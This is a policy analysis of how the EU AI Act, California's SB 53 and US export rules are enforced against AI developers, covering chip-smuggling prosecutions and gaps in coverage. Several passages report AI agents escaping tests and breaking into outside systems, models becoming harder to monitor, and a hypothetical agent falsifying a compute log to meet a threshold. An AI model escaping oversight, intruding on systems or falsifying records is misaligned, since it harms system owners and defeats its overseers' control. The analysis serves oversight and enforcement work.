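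In November 2026, three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders asking them to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, including their compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They have a good case, because a provider that calculates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify anyone, and nobody outside the company sees the calculation. The AI Office could start by requesting the technical documentation of models that seem to be just under the threshold.

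### The AI Office's first requests

A missing training data summary is much easier to detect than unreported compute, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and passed four. It found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the duty to publish had applied since August 2025. The same month, an AI Office official said that larger providers were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

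By August 7, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, many more summaries were public. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a Dublin research group to which Blankvoort belongs, counted 39 and judged that 20 models still lacked one. The timing suggests but does not prove that the prospect of fines persuaded companies to publish when the duty itself had not. The two counts were separate exercises, and some companies may have been preparing their summaries all along.

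The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal article on Mondaq gives August 29, but August 24 is much more likely. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* was online by August 26, and in it EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen already says that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

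August 29 was also a Saturday. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that the Commission confirmed the requests to the press on September 1. Its account of the statement does not include the date the letters were sent.

Some of the requests were for information about safety and security, including outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. Others were for information about copyright compliance and for the missing data summaries. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the second kind, and that none of them had published a detailed summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesperson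 Thomas Regnier using the same figure for both kinds together. He declined to name the companies, so outsiders could not check how many received each kind.

A company on the list has not necessarily broken the law. If all its models were on the EU market before August 2025, its summaries are not due until August 2027. A request is a good way to find out whether it has, because it puts a specific question to the company with a deadline for answering, and the company can no longer claim that it overlooked the summary.

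Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional. According to Mondaq, a company can decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but any answer it gives must be truthful. Under Article 91 of the Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must answer, and can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

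### What the AI Office asked next

The companies that received the safety questions replied, but by then the AI Office had more questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. It sent these to OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office asked how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Uuk adds that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

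Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Not knowing would be an honest reason for a late report, but it might also point to a worse problem, because a company that cannot see what its agents are doing will struggle to manage their risks.

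It is also unclear whether the Act required reports of these incidents. Lawyers disagree about what the Act covers (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but starts to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

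The official's answer would make the escape reportable. But if the Act did not apply until the agents got out, the company may have had no duty under it to prevent the escape. The Commission could reply that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell powerful models in the EU and must assess the risks of developing them. That argument is stronger for a model already on sale than for one that has never been released.

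The AI Office received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that stage, it had not found that either company had failed to file a report.

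### OpenAI's delay over Australia's Medicare portal

In October, Virkkunen listed Australian websites among the targets of escaped agents, according to Punto Informatico. In one case, OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The delay counts as unreported activity only if a binding rule required OpenAI to report the access, and the AI laws then in force do not seem to have required this.

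SB 53 is the most obvious candidate, because OpenAI is a Californian company. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Access to a website could still qualify if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report to California. A report under the EU's rules would have gone to Brussels, and New York's law was not yet in force. Australia appears to have no frontier AI law.

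Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds personal data to report serious breaches. For Medicare, that would normally be the responsible government agency. OpenAI might also have had privacy duties if the agents had copied patients' records to its systems, but merely accessing the records would probably not have created them.

On this reading, OpenAI had no duty to tell anyone in Australia what it knew, even if the access itself broke other laws. The agency did have a duty to report a serious breach, but it might not have known about this one. A simple rule could fix this by requiring developers who discover that their model has entered a system without permission to warn the system's owner within a few days.

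## Deliberate evasion: proving knowledge and concealment

An official can often prove that a filing is missing just by checking whether it arrived. Proving that the company withheld it deliberately takes evidence of what its people knew, and the company holds most of that evidence. What the official must prove depends on the law, since some rules penalise careless or even blameless mistakes, while others apply only to people who knew they were doing wrong.

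### The mental state that each law requires

| Rule | Operative words | Effect of an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: fines on providers of general-purpose models | "intentionally or negligently" | No fine if the provider took proper care |
| SB 53: missing reports, departures from a framework | None | Still a breach |
| SB 53: false statements | "in good faith and reasonable" | Excused only if the mistake was reasonable |
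| US export rules: shipping without a licence | None | Still a civil violation |
| US export rules: dealing in goods involved in a violation | "with knowledge" | No violation of this rule |
| US export rules: evasion | "with intent to evade" | No violation of this rule |
| US export law: crimes | "willfully" | No crime |

The EU wording comes from *Article 101*, an official European Commission copy of the Act's rule on these fines. Because negligence is enough, the Commission could fine a provider like Halden, which never added up its training compute, without deciding whether anyone had lied. Intent may still raise the fine.

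According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law's rule on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk and how it implements its framework. Arden's claim to the Attorney General that the law does not apply to it is false, but it is about compute rather than risk, so this rule may not cover it. The state could still use the letter as evidence that the company meant to hide.

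According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added the good-faith exception by amendment. The exception covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable. An executive who sincerely believes a model is safe but has never looked at the test results meets only the first requirement.

An exporter that misreads the export rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and ships a chip without a licence can owe a civil penalty. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the exporter acted "willfully". US courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke.

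### What a company knows when its staff each know a part

Suppose nobody at Arden had edited the logs. An engineer knows how much compute the model took, a finance manager knows the company's revenue, and a lawyer knows the thresholds in SB 53. If they never share this information with each other, none of them knows that Arden is a large frontier developer, and it is unclear whether Arden, as a company, knows it.

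A US appeals court faced a similar problem in 1987. A customer of the Bank of New England had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the required reports. The court accepted that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. It also allowed the jury to find that the bank had acted wilfully if, as an organisation, it had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report.

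Another appeals court rejected this adding-up in 2010, in a case about false claims for payment under a government contract. It held that a company does not knowingly make a false claim just because several innocent employees each know part of the truth. This seems the better rule for identifying deliberate evasion. Three people at Arden who each know one harmless fact have not decided to break the law, although their failure to talk to one another could well be negligent.

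California's Civil Code takes a middle course for civil cases, treating a company as having notice of whatever its staff should have passed on with ordinary care. This makes no difference when a document required by SB 53 is missing, but it could matter when a press officer honestly repeats a safety claim that the engineers know is false. SB 53 does not specify whose good faith counts, but publishing the claim without asking the engineers would be hard to defend as reasonable.

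The law is simpler when one employee knows everything. Under US federal criminal law, a company is generally liable for a crime an employee commits while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee acted against the company's instructions. EU law can be similarly strict. In a 2023 data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator must show that a company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but need not show that management took part or knew. The EU courts may well read Article 101 the same way.

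A recent trial tested how far a few employees' conduct can implicate a large company. On November 24, 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and three affiliates on 10 of 12 counts. The charges concerned stolen trade secrets and business in countries under US sanctions, not chip smuggling, and no individuals were on trial (The Korea Times (2026), *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Huawei's lawyers blamed isolated episodes involving a few of its more than 200,000 employees. The prosecution told jurors that "the tone was set at the top" (Frank (2026), *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*).

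The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that it had operated as a criminal enterprise, and of conspiring to obstruct justice. Juries do not give reasons, but these jurors apparently held the company responsible for particular acts without believing it was corrupt throughout. Huawei says it will appeal, and the judge plans to sentence it on September 14, 2027, according to The Business Times' *Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026).

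### Choosing not to find out

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding a fact that one already suspects. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required both that the person believe the fact is probably true and that they take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

If Arden's head of compliance suspects that a run has passed 10^26 FLOP and tells the engineers to stop calculating totals, she meets both requirements, and a court could treat her as if she knew. Nobody at Halden suspected anything or avoided the calculation, so Halden was at worst negligent.

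The export rules define knowledge more broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts. GW Thompson Law describes a company, Unisol, that sold thermal cameras for export to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the licences it needed. BIS alleged that Unisol acted with knowledge of a violation, because it had ignored a warning that the cameras were subject to controls. BIS could have alleged only that Unisol exported without a licence. Unisol agreed to the allegations.

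### The chip-smuggling prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer deliberately evaded a frontier AI law. The closest cases involve people accused of sending AI chips to China without the required US licences. The table separates guilty pleas from unproven allegations.

| Defendants | Charges | Value | Evidence of intent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
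| Hsu and Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful export | At least $160 million, including attempts | False shipping papers, money from China | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Yuan | Conspiracy to violate export controls | No separate figure | Discussions about giving officials false information | Allegations, December 2025 |
| Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle | No separate figure | False customers and labels | Allegations, December 2025 |
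| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | Smuggling, conspiracy and money laundering | Hundreds of chips | A front company, false contracts | Allegations, November 2025 |
| Sun | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle, defraud the US and obstruct justice | At least $510 million diverted, out of $2.5 billion in orders, according to the indictment | Dummy servers, false statements to an inspector | Guilty plea, October 2026 |
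| Liaw and Chang | The first three of Sun's charges | The same | False records, encrypted messages | Liaw denies the charges; Chang is a fugitive |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Millions of dollars | A plan to ship through Thailand | Allegations, March 2026 |
| Lui | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | More than $300 million | False customer details, a contradictory email | Allegations, October 2026 |

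**Operation Gatekeeper** was a federal investigation into a network sending Nvidia chips to China. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, misdescribed both the goods and their recipients on shipping papers, and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. An honest exporter might put a chip in the wrong customs category, but would be much less likely to get the recipient wrong too. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors also called Hao Global a shell company with almost no assets, which made it an unlikely buyer. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

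Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China, and that he helped to devise a story for getting detained goods released. If they can prove this, the discussions will be strong evidence that he knew the exports were illegal, because a lawful shipment would not need a cover story. The case against Fanyue Gong relies more on physical evidence, including chips that his workers allegedly relabelled with the name of a fake company.

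The largest case by value involves **diverted servers**. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. In the press release, the $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought, though press reports often give it as the value diverted.

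The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Supermicro. Wally Liaw, one of the accused, co-founded the company and sat on its board. The defendants allegedly used non-working copies of servers to fool both the manufacturer's compliance team and a government inspector. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026 (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

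Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court has moved his trial to March 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave the earlier date of November 2. Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt, but Sun could testify against him.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the alleged conduct violated the company's policies and compliance controls. After a review in August, the company added that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That claim does not cover Liaw, who was no longer on the board. If a jury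 convicts him, the company's position will be awkward, because a director's knowledge often counts as the company's and the sales brought in revenue. In the company's favour, the alleged conspirators went to great lengths to deceive its compliance staff.

The case against Greg Lui shows how prosecutors use conflicting documents. His California company allegedly told chip manufacturers that its customers were in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on October 1. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites a purchase order for 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, and a packing list that gives their destination as Kuala Lumpur. It also cites an email in which an alleged co-conspirator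 told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The email is good evidence of where the servers went, but weaker evidence of what Lui knew, because he did not write it. Prosecutors will have to show that he knew the servers' destination when he gave the paperwork to the manufacturer.

Two other groups of defendants face charges on similar evidence: four people accused in November 2025 (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*) and three accused in March 2026 (MCAC, 2026, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). In a further case, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

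We can't tell from these cases how many violations are deliberate. Prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, so a case with false papers and incriminating messages is more likely to reach court than one involving an ambiguous mistake.

### What turns a missing filing into a deliberate one

**False records** are the most useful evidence when they contradict something the company could not alter. Arden's cloud invoices, for example, might show far more chip time than its edited log. Investigators would then look for an earlier copy of the log and find out who changed it and whether they did so before or after the Attorney General's letter. A wrong number that appears in every copy from the first day is more likely to be a mistake.

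**Internal messages** can show that someone knew the truth while the company was saying something else. Arden would struggle to explain an email that reads "the real total is 3e26, but use the other sheet for the state". Most messages are less clear. An engineer who writes "we're probably over the limit" may be guessing, joking, or referring to a different limit, such as the electricity budget. Investigators need to know who received the message and what they did next.

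Legal advice is usually confidential, so investigators may not see staff's frankest messages about the law. But a company that defends itself by saying it relied on its lawyers' advice generally has to disclose that advice. If Ellery used this defense for its "research preview", it would also have to reveal what it had told its lawyers.

**Repetition** can have an innocent explanation. Brook could miss four quarterly risk summaries in a row because nobody replaced the employee who prepared them. But if the state writes after the first missed summary and a manager acknowledges the letter, then by the third missed deadline Brook is either choosing not to file or unable to organise a simple task, and an official can fairly ask for its internal messages. The penalty guidelines in BIS's *Part 766* treat prior notice, a pattern of violations and concealment as aggravating factors.

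A direct question has much the same effect as a warning, because it gives a company the chance to correct anything it overlooked. A false answer after that is much harder to blame on an oversight. In the Huawei trial, prosecutors said that the company's banks started asking about its business in Iran after press reports in 2012 and 2013, and that Huawei misled them.

**Whistleblowers** can explain what the documents leave out, such as who ordered a change to a log and what reason they gave. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can now report developers that fail to disclose critical safety incidents, and large developers that make false statements about their frameworks or do not follow them. The law explicitly protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature text requires them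 to have "reasonable cause" to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's definition of catastrophic risk sets too high a standard for whistleblowers. This is a fair criticism of the first ground, but an Arden engineer who sees a colleague edit the logs could use the second and report that the company has broken the law, without having to show that its model might kill anyone.

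A bigger gap is that lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, even though contractors can be close enough to see everything, as Sun was. Any insider's account also needs checking, since the witness may hold a grudge, have taken part, or know only one side of a decision.

### How much a single false record proves

A worked example with invented figures shows how far one piece of evidence should move an official. Suppose that companies have deliberately concealed 10% of missed filings. Investigators find false records in 40% of those cases, and in 2% of the others, where a clerk may have copied the wrong number. Out of 1,000 missed filings, this gives:

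| | Concealed | Not concealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| No false record | 60 | 882 | 942 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 58 cases with a false record, 40 involve concealment:

40 ÷ 58 ≈ 69%

A false record therefore raises the probability of concealment from 10% to about 69%. That is ample reason to investigate, but it leaves almost a one-in-three chance that the company concealed nothing. Finding no false record lowers the probability only to 60 ÷ 942, or about 6%, because most companies that concealed something left no false record.

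The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If 2% of missed filings involve concealment, the same false record raises the probability to just 29%. Nobody has reliable figures for frontier AI developers, so an official who distrusts the industry will interpret the same log very differently from one who trusts it.

A second clue can remove much of the doubt. Suppose contradictory messages appear in 30% of the concealed cases and 3% of the rest. Among the 58 cases, about 12 of the 40 concealed ones and 0.5 of the 18 others would have both clues, so the probability of concealment would rise to about 96%. But this calculation assumes the clues are independent. If the message just repeats the wrong number from the log, one clerical error produced both clues, and the official learns very little from the second.

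Even 96% should not decide a case by itself. A civil court asks whether the allegation is more likely than not to be true, and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Either court would want evidence of what this company did, not how often other companies lie. The calculation is more useful for deciding which cases to investigate first.

### When an AI agent breaks the rule

An AI agent can break into a system or alter a record without being told to. Since the law does not treat an agent as an employee or a person, there is no recognised "intent" to attribute to the company. SB 53 counts some cases of a model deceiving its own developer as critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, 2025), so it would be odd to treat that deception as the developer's own.

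Courts have looked at the people behind simpler software. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a trading firm knew when its program made hugely profitable trades because of a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, and it considered what the programmer had known and intended. The program followed fixed rules, so the programmer could have predicted what it would do. The developers of a frontier model do not write its behaviour line by line, so an unexpected act reveals much less about what they wanted.

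The instructions and the developer's reaction are better evidence. Suppose an Arden manager tells an agent, "Make sure this run comes in under 10^26." The agent has access to the logs and changes the total instead of shortening the run. If the manager wanted a shorter run and never saw the change, she did not intend a false record. If she read the agent's summary, understood what it had done and left the false total in place, she became responsible for the concealment. Saved records of the agent's instructions and actions could show more reliably than her memory which of these happened. The agent's own written explanation is less reliable, because models do not always accurately describe why they acted.

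An agent's first escape from a test may show only that the controls were weak. If staff then repeat the test with the same controls, they know the agent could escape again, so a second escape would be good evidence of negligence or recklessness. It would still not show that they wanted the agent to escape. In California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, warnings that OpenAI's staff received before July would therefore be better evidence of the company's state of mind than the attack itself.

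Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company sued for harm caused by its AI cannot defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. Ruling out that defense does not prove intent, however. The European Commission may not need to prove intent to impose EU fines, since failing to supervise an agent properly could be negligent.

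## Activity outside any regime

Calder trains and sells its model in a country with no AI law, so it has no AI duties to breach. Other developers are outside the rules for different reasons, and what a regulator can do depends on the reason.

| Why no rule applies | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The country has no frontier AI law | A model sold only in the UK | A new statute, or sales abroad |
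| The state has not joined an agreement | China and the Council of Europe's AI convention | Joining, then passing a law |
| The model is below the threshold | DeepSeek-R1 | More training, a lower threshold or a regulator's decision |
| An exemption applies | A small OpenAI model for studying how neural networks work | Commercial use |
| The rule has ended or has not begun | The 2023 US reporting order; the EU's high-risk rules | A new rule, or the start date |

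The UK has no frontier AI law under which it could demand a safety report, and its AI Security Institute can test models only if developers agree. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that the government had promised a frontier AI bill for 2025. *AI report card update!* (2026), a review by the law firm Lewis Silkin, found that a year of promises had produced little binding legislation. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for an AI bill. A British developer must still obey data protection and consumer law, and also the EU AI Act if it sells its model in the EU, so companies that sell worldwide have AI duties somewhere.

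No treaty limits the training of frontier models, so no state can yet operate outside one. The closest example is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which requires its parties to protect human rights and democracy when they use it. The EU, the UK and the United States have signed the convention. China took no part in the negotiations and does not appear to have signed. The convention binds states, so a company has no duties under it until its government passes a law.

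Compute thresholds leave out some capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a figure of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. That is 40% of the EU's threshold and 4% of California's. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be matched in three years with

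10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below both thresholds. Caputo adds that "reasoning" models gain some of their ability from extra computation while they answer a question, which a limit on training compute may miss.

The EU's research exemption is easiest to apply to small experimental models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) mentions one that OpenAI built, similar to the outdated GPT-2, with most of its weights set to zero so that researchers could follow its computations.

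A 2023 US order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so a Californian company that trained and retired such a model in between did not have to report it under either rule. Officials should check when the conduct took place, because repealing a rule does not always cancel penalties for earlier breaches. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect. According to Help Net Security, the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

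### Internal use before release

AI companies often use their models internally before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and Pistillo cites a METR estimate that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. An internal model may write code, run experiments or help train its successor, so it can cause harm before it has any customers.

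It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models used only in-house, because its duties for general-purpose models generally begin only when a provider places the model on the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves a gap for unreleased models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house.

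Pistillo's best argument for coverage has three steps:

1. A company that uses a model internally usually builds it into an AI system, such as a coding agent with access to files and chips.
2. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, which can include systems for its own use in the EU.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service.

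A recital can help a court interpret the Act but cannot override it, so the argument is not conclusive. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could probably claim this exemption for a model that sorts staff expenses, but it would struggle to claim it for one that writes code for its next product. The exemption also supports Pistillo's reading, because it would be unnecessary if the Act never covered internal use.

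Even on this reading, the Act does not cover testing before a model goes into use, so the dispute over agents that escape from tests remains. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The Act exempts scientific research but does not define it. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which separates scientific research from product development by scale and purpose. By analogy, training a deliberately flawed model to study deception would be scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product development. Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful criterion, because some pure science projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

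SB 53 is much clearer. A large developer's framework must assess catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the developer's summaries to the state cover the same risk. But the public transparency report is due only before a new model becomes available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). The state may therefore learn about the risks of a model that the public doesn't know exists.

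The table applies both laws to a large Californian developer that has an office in Dublin and plans to sell its model in the EU.

| Stage | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Mostly outside, though notice of reaching 10^25 FLOP may be due | Safety framework and incident reports |
| Internal use in California only | Probably outside, unless staff in the EU use the output | The same, plus summaries of internal risks |
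| Internal use in Dublin | Arguably inside | The same as for use in California |
| Release in both places | Inside | All of these, plus a transparency report |

The company could avoid much of the doubt by keeping the model and its output away from its Dublin staff until release.

### Models that companies withhold

A company can also stay outside a law by not offering its model where the law applies. This is lawful, because AI laws do not require anyone to sell a model. If a company keeps a model out of Europe because it cannot meet European safety rules, the rules are arguably having their intended effect.

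*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The other three presumably had no clear main cause.

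The 68 cases probably cover fewer than 68 models. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to about 67, so the study seems to count a model twice if it was late or missing in both markets.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. The GovAI study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Euronews (2026) includes the Act among the reasons most often cited for late European launches of AI tools and services, but companies may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that a product was not ready. GovAI's attributions have the same weakness where they rely on what companies said.

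It is also too early to judge the AI Act from these data. The duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until after the study ended. The report has not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only four companies, and one of them, Meta, delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU.

Delays have generally become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the study found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or UK. The UK has never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, although developers there could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. GovAI suggests US security policy may now be the bigger obstacle, since export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

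### Broken promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Several companies missed the publication deadline, but this broke no law because the commitments were voluntary.

SB 53 has since made some of these promises enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework includes its promise not to deploy a dangerous model, breaking that promise in 2026 could lead to a fine as well as the reputational damage it would have caused in 2025.

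Meta did not break a promise or a law by refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice. X signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Soares, so it has promised nothing under the code about copyright or transparency. A signatory that ignores the code does not automatically breach the Act, but it can no longer use the code as evidence that it complies. The Commission must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

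The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has less legal force than the code. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory never hires an auditor, officials can criticise it but cannot fine it under the accord.

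A promise can become enforceable in several ways:

- A statute may require the company to keep it, as SB 53 does for published frameworks.
- A regulator may formally accept it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can make a provider's offer to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.
- The company may put it in a contract, which allows the other party to sue.
- The company may use it to mislead customers or investors, which can break consumer or securities law.

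It can be hard to prove that a promise was misleading. A company that promises an audit and later changes its mind has not necessarily lied. A regulator would have a stronger case if the company had falsely claimed to have an auditor already, or had never intended to hire one.

### What regulators can do

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, it can consider the model's test results and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Once a model is designated, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation works best when regulators already know which models to look at. Caputo warns that identifying them will become harder if many more companies produce frontier models.

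If no law covers a model, lawmakers have to pass a new law or widen an existing one. California's Department of Technology must complete its first review of the evidence by January 1, 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. The department can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. Any change should apply only to later conduct, or the state would be punishing companies for breaking a rule that did not exist when they acted.

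Regulators can also set conditions for entering their market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to them. Calder would have to accept these conditions if it wanted customers in Paris. A developer with no interest in Europe can ignore them. GovAI's findings suggest that regulation can keep some products out of a market.

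If Calder wants nothing from foreign markets, other countries can still negotiate. They could offer help with safety testing in return for information about the model, or ask Calder's government to adopt a law. Calder can refuse, but it has a reason to cooperate if it expects to sell abroad later.

### How treaty proposals treat non-members

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. The United States and China would lead it. Members would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Because a single country outside the treaty could still build superintelligence, the draft is very tough on non-members:

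- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them.
- Members could use their intelligence services to look for dangerous AI projects in non-member countries.
- If members had credible evidence that a non-member was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities.
- A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

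Scher and colleagues argue that being explicit about the use of force would strengthen deterrence and allow for safeguards. A state that attacked would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had ended.

But the legal basis for using force is doubtful. The draft treaty allows force against non-members that act "in violation of" its articles, although a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments reject pre-emptive self-defence even against conventional weapons.

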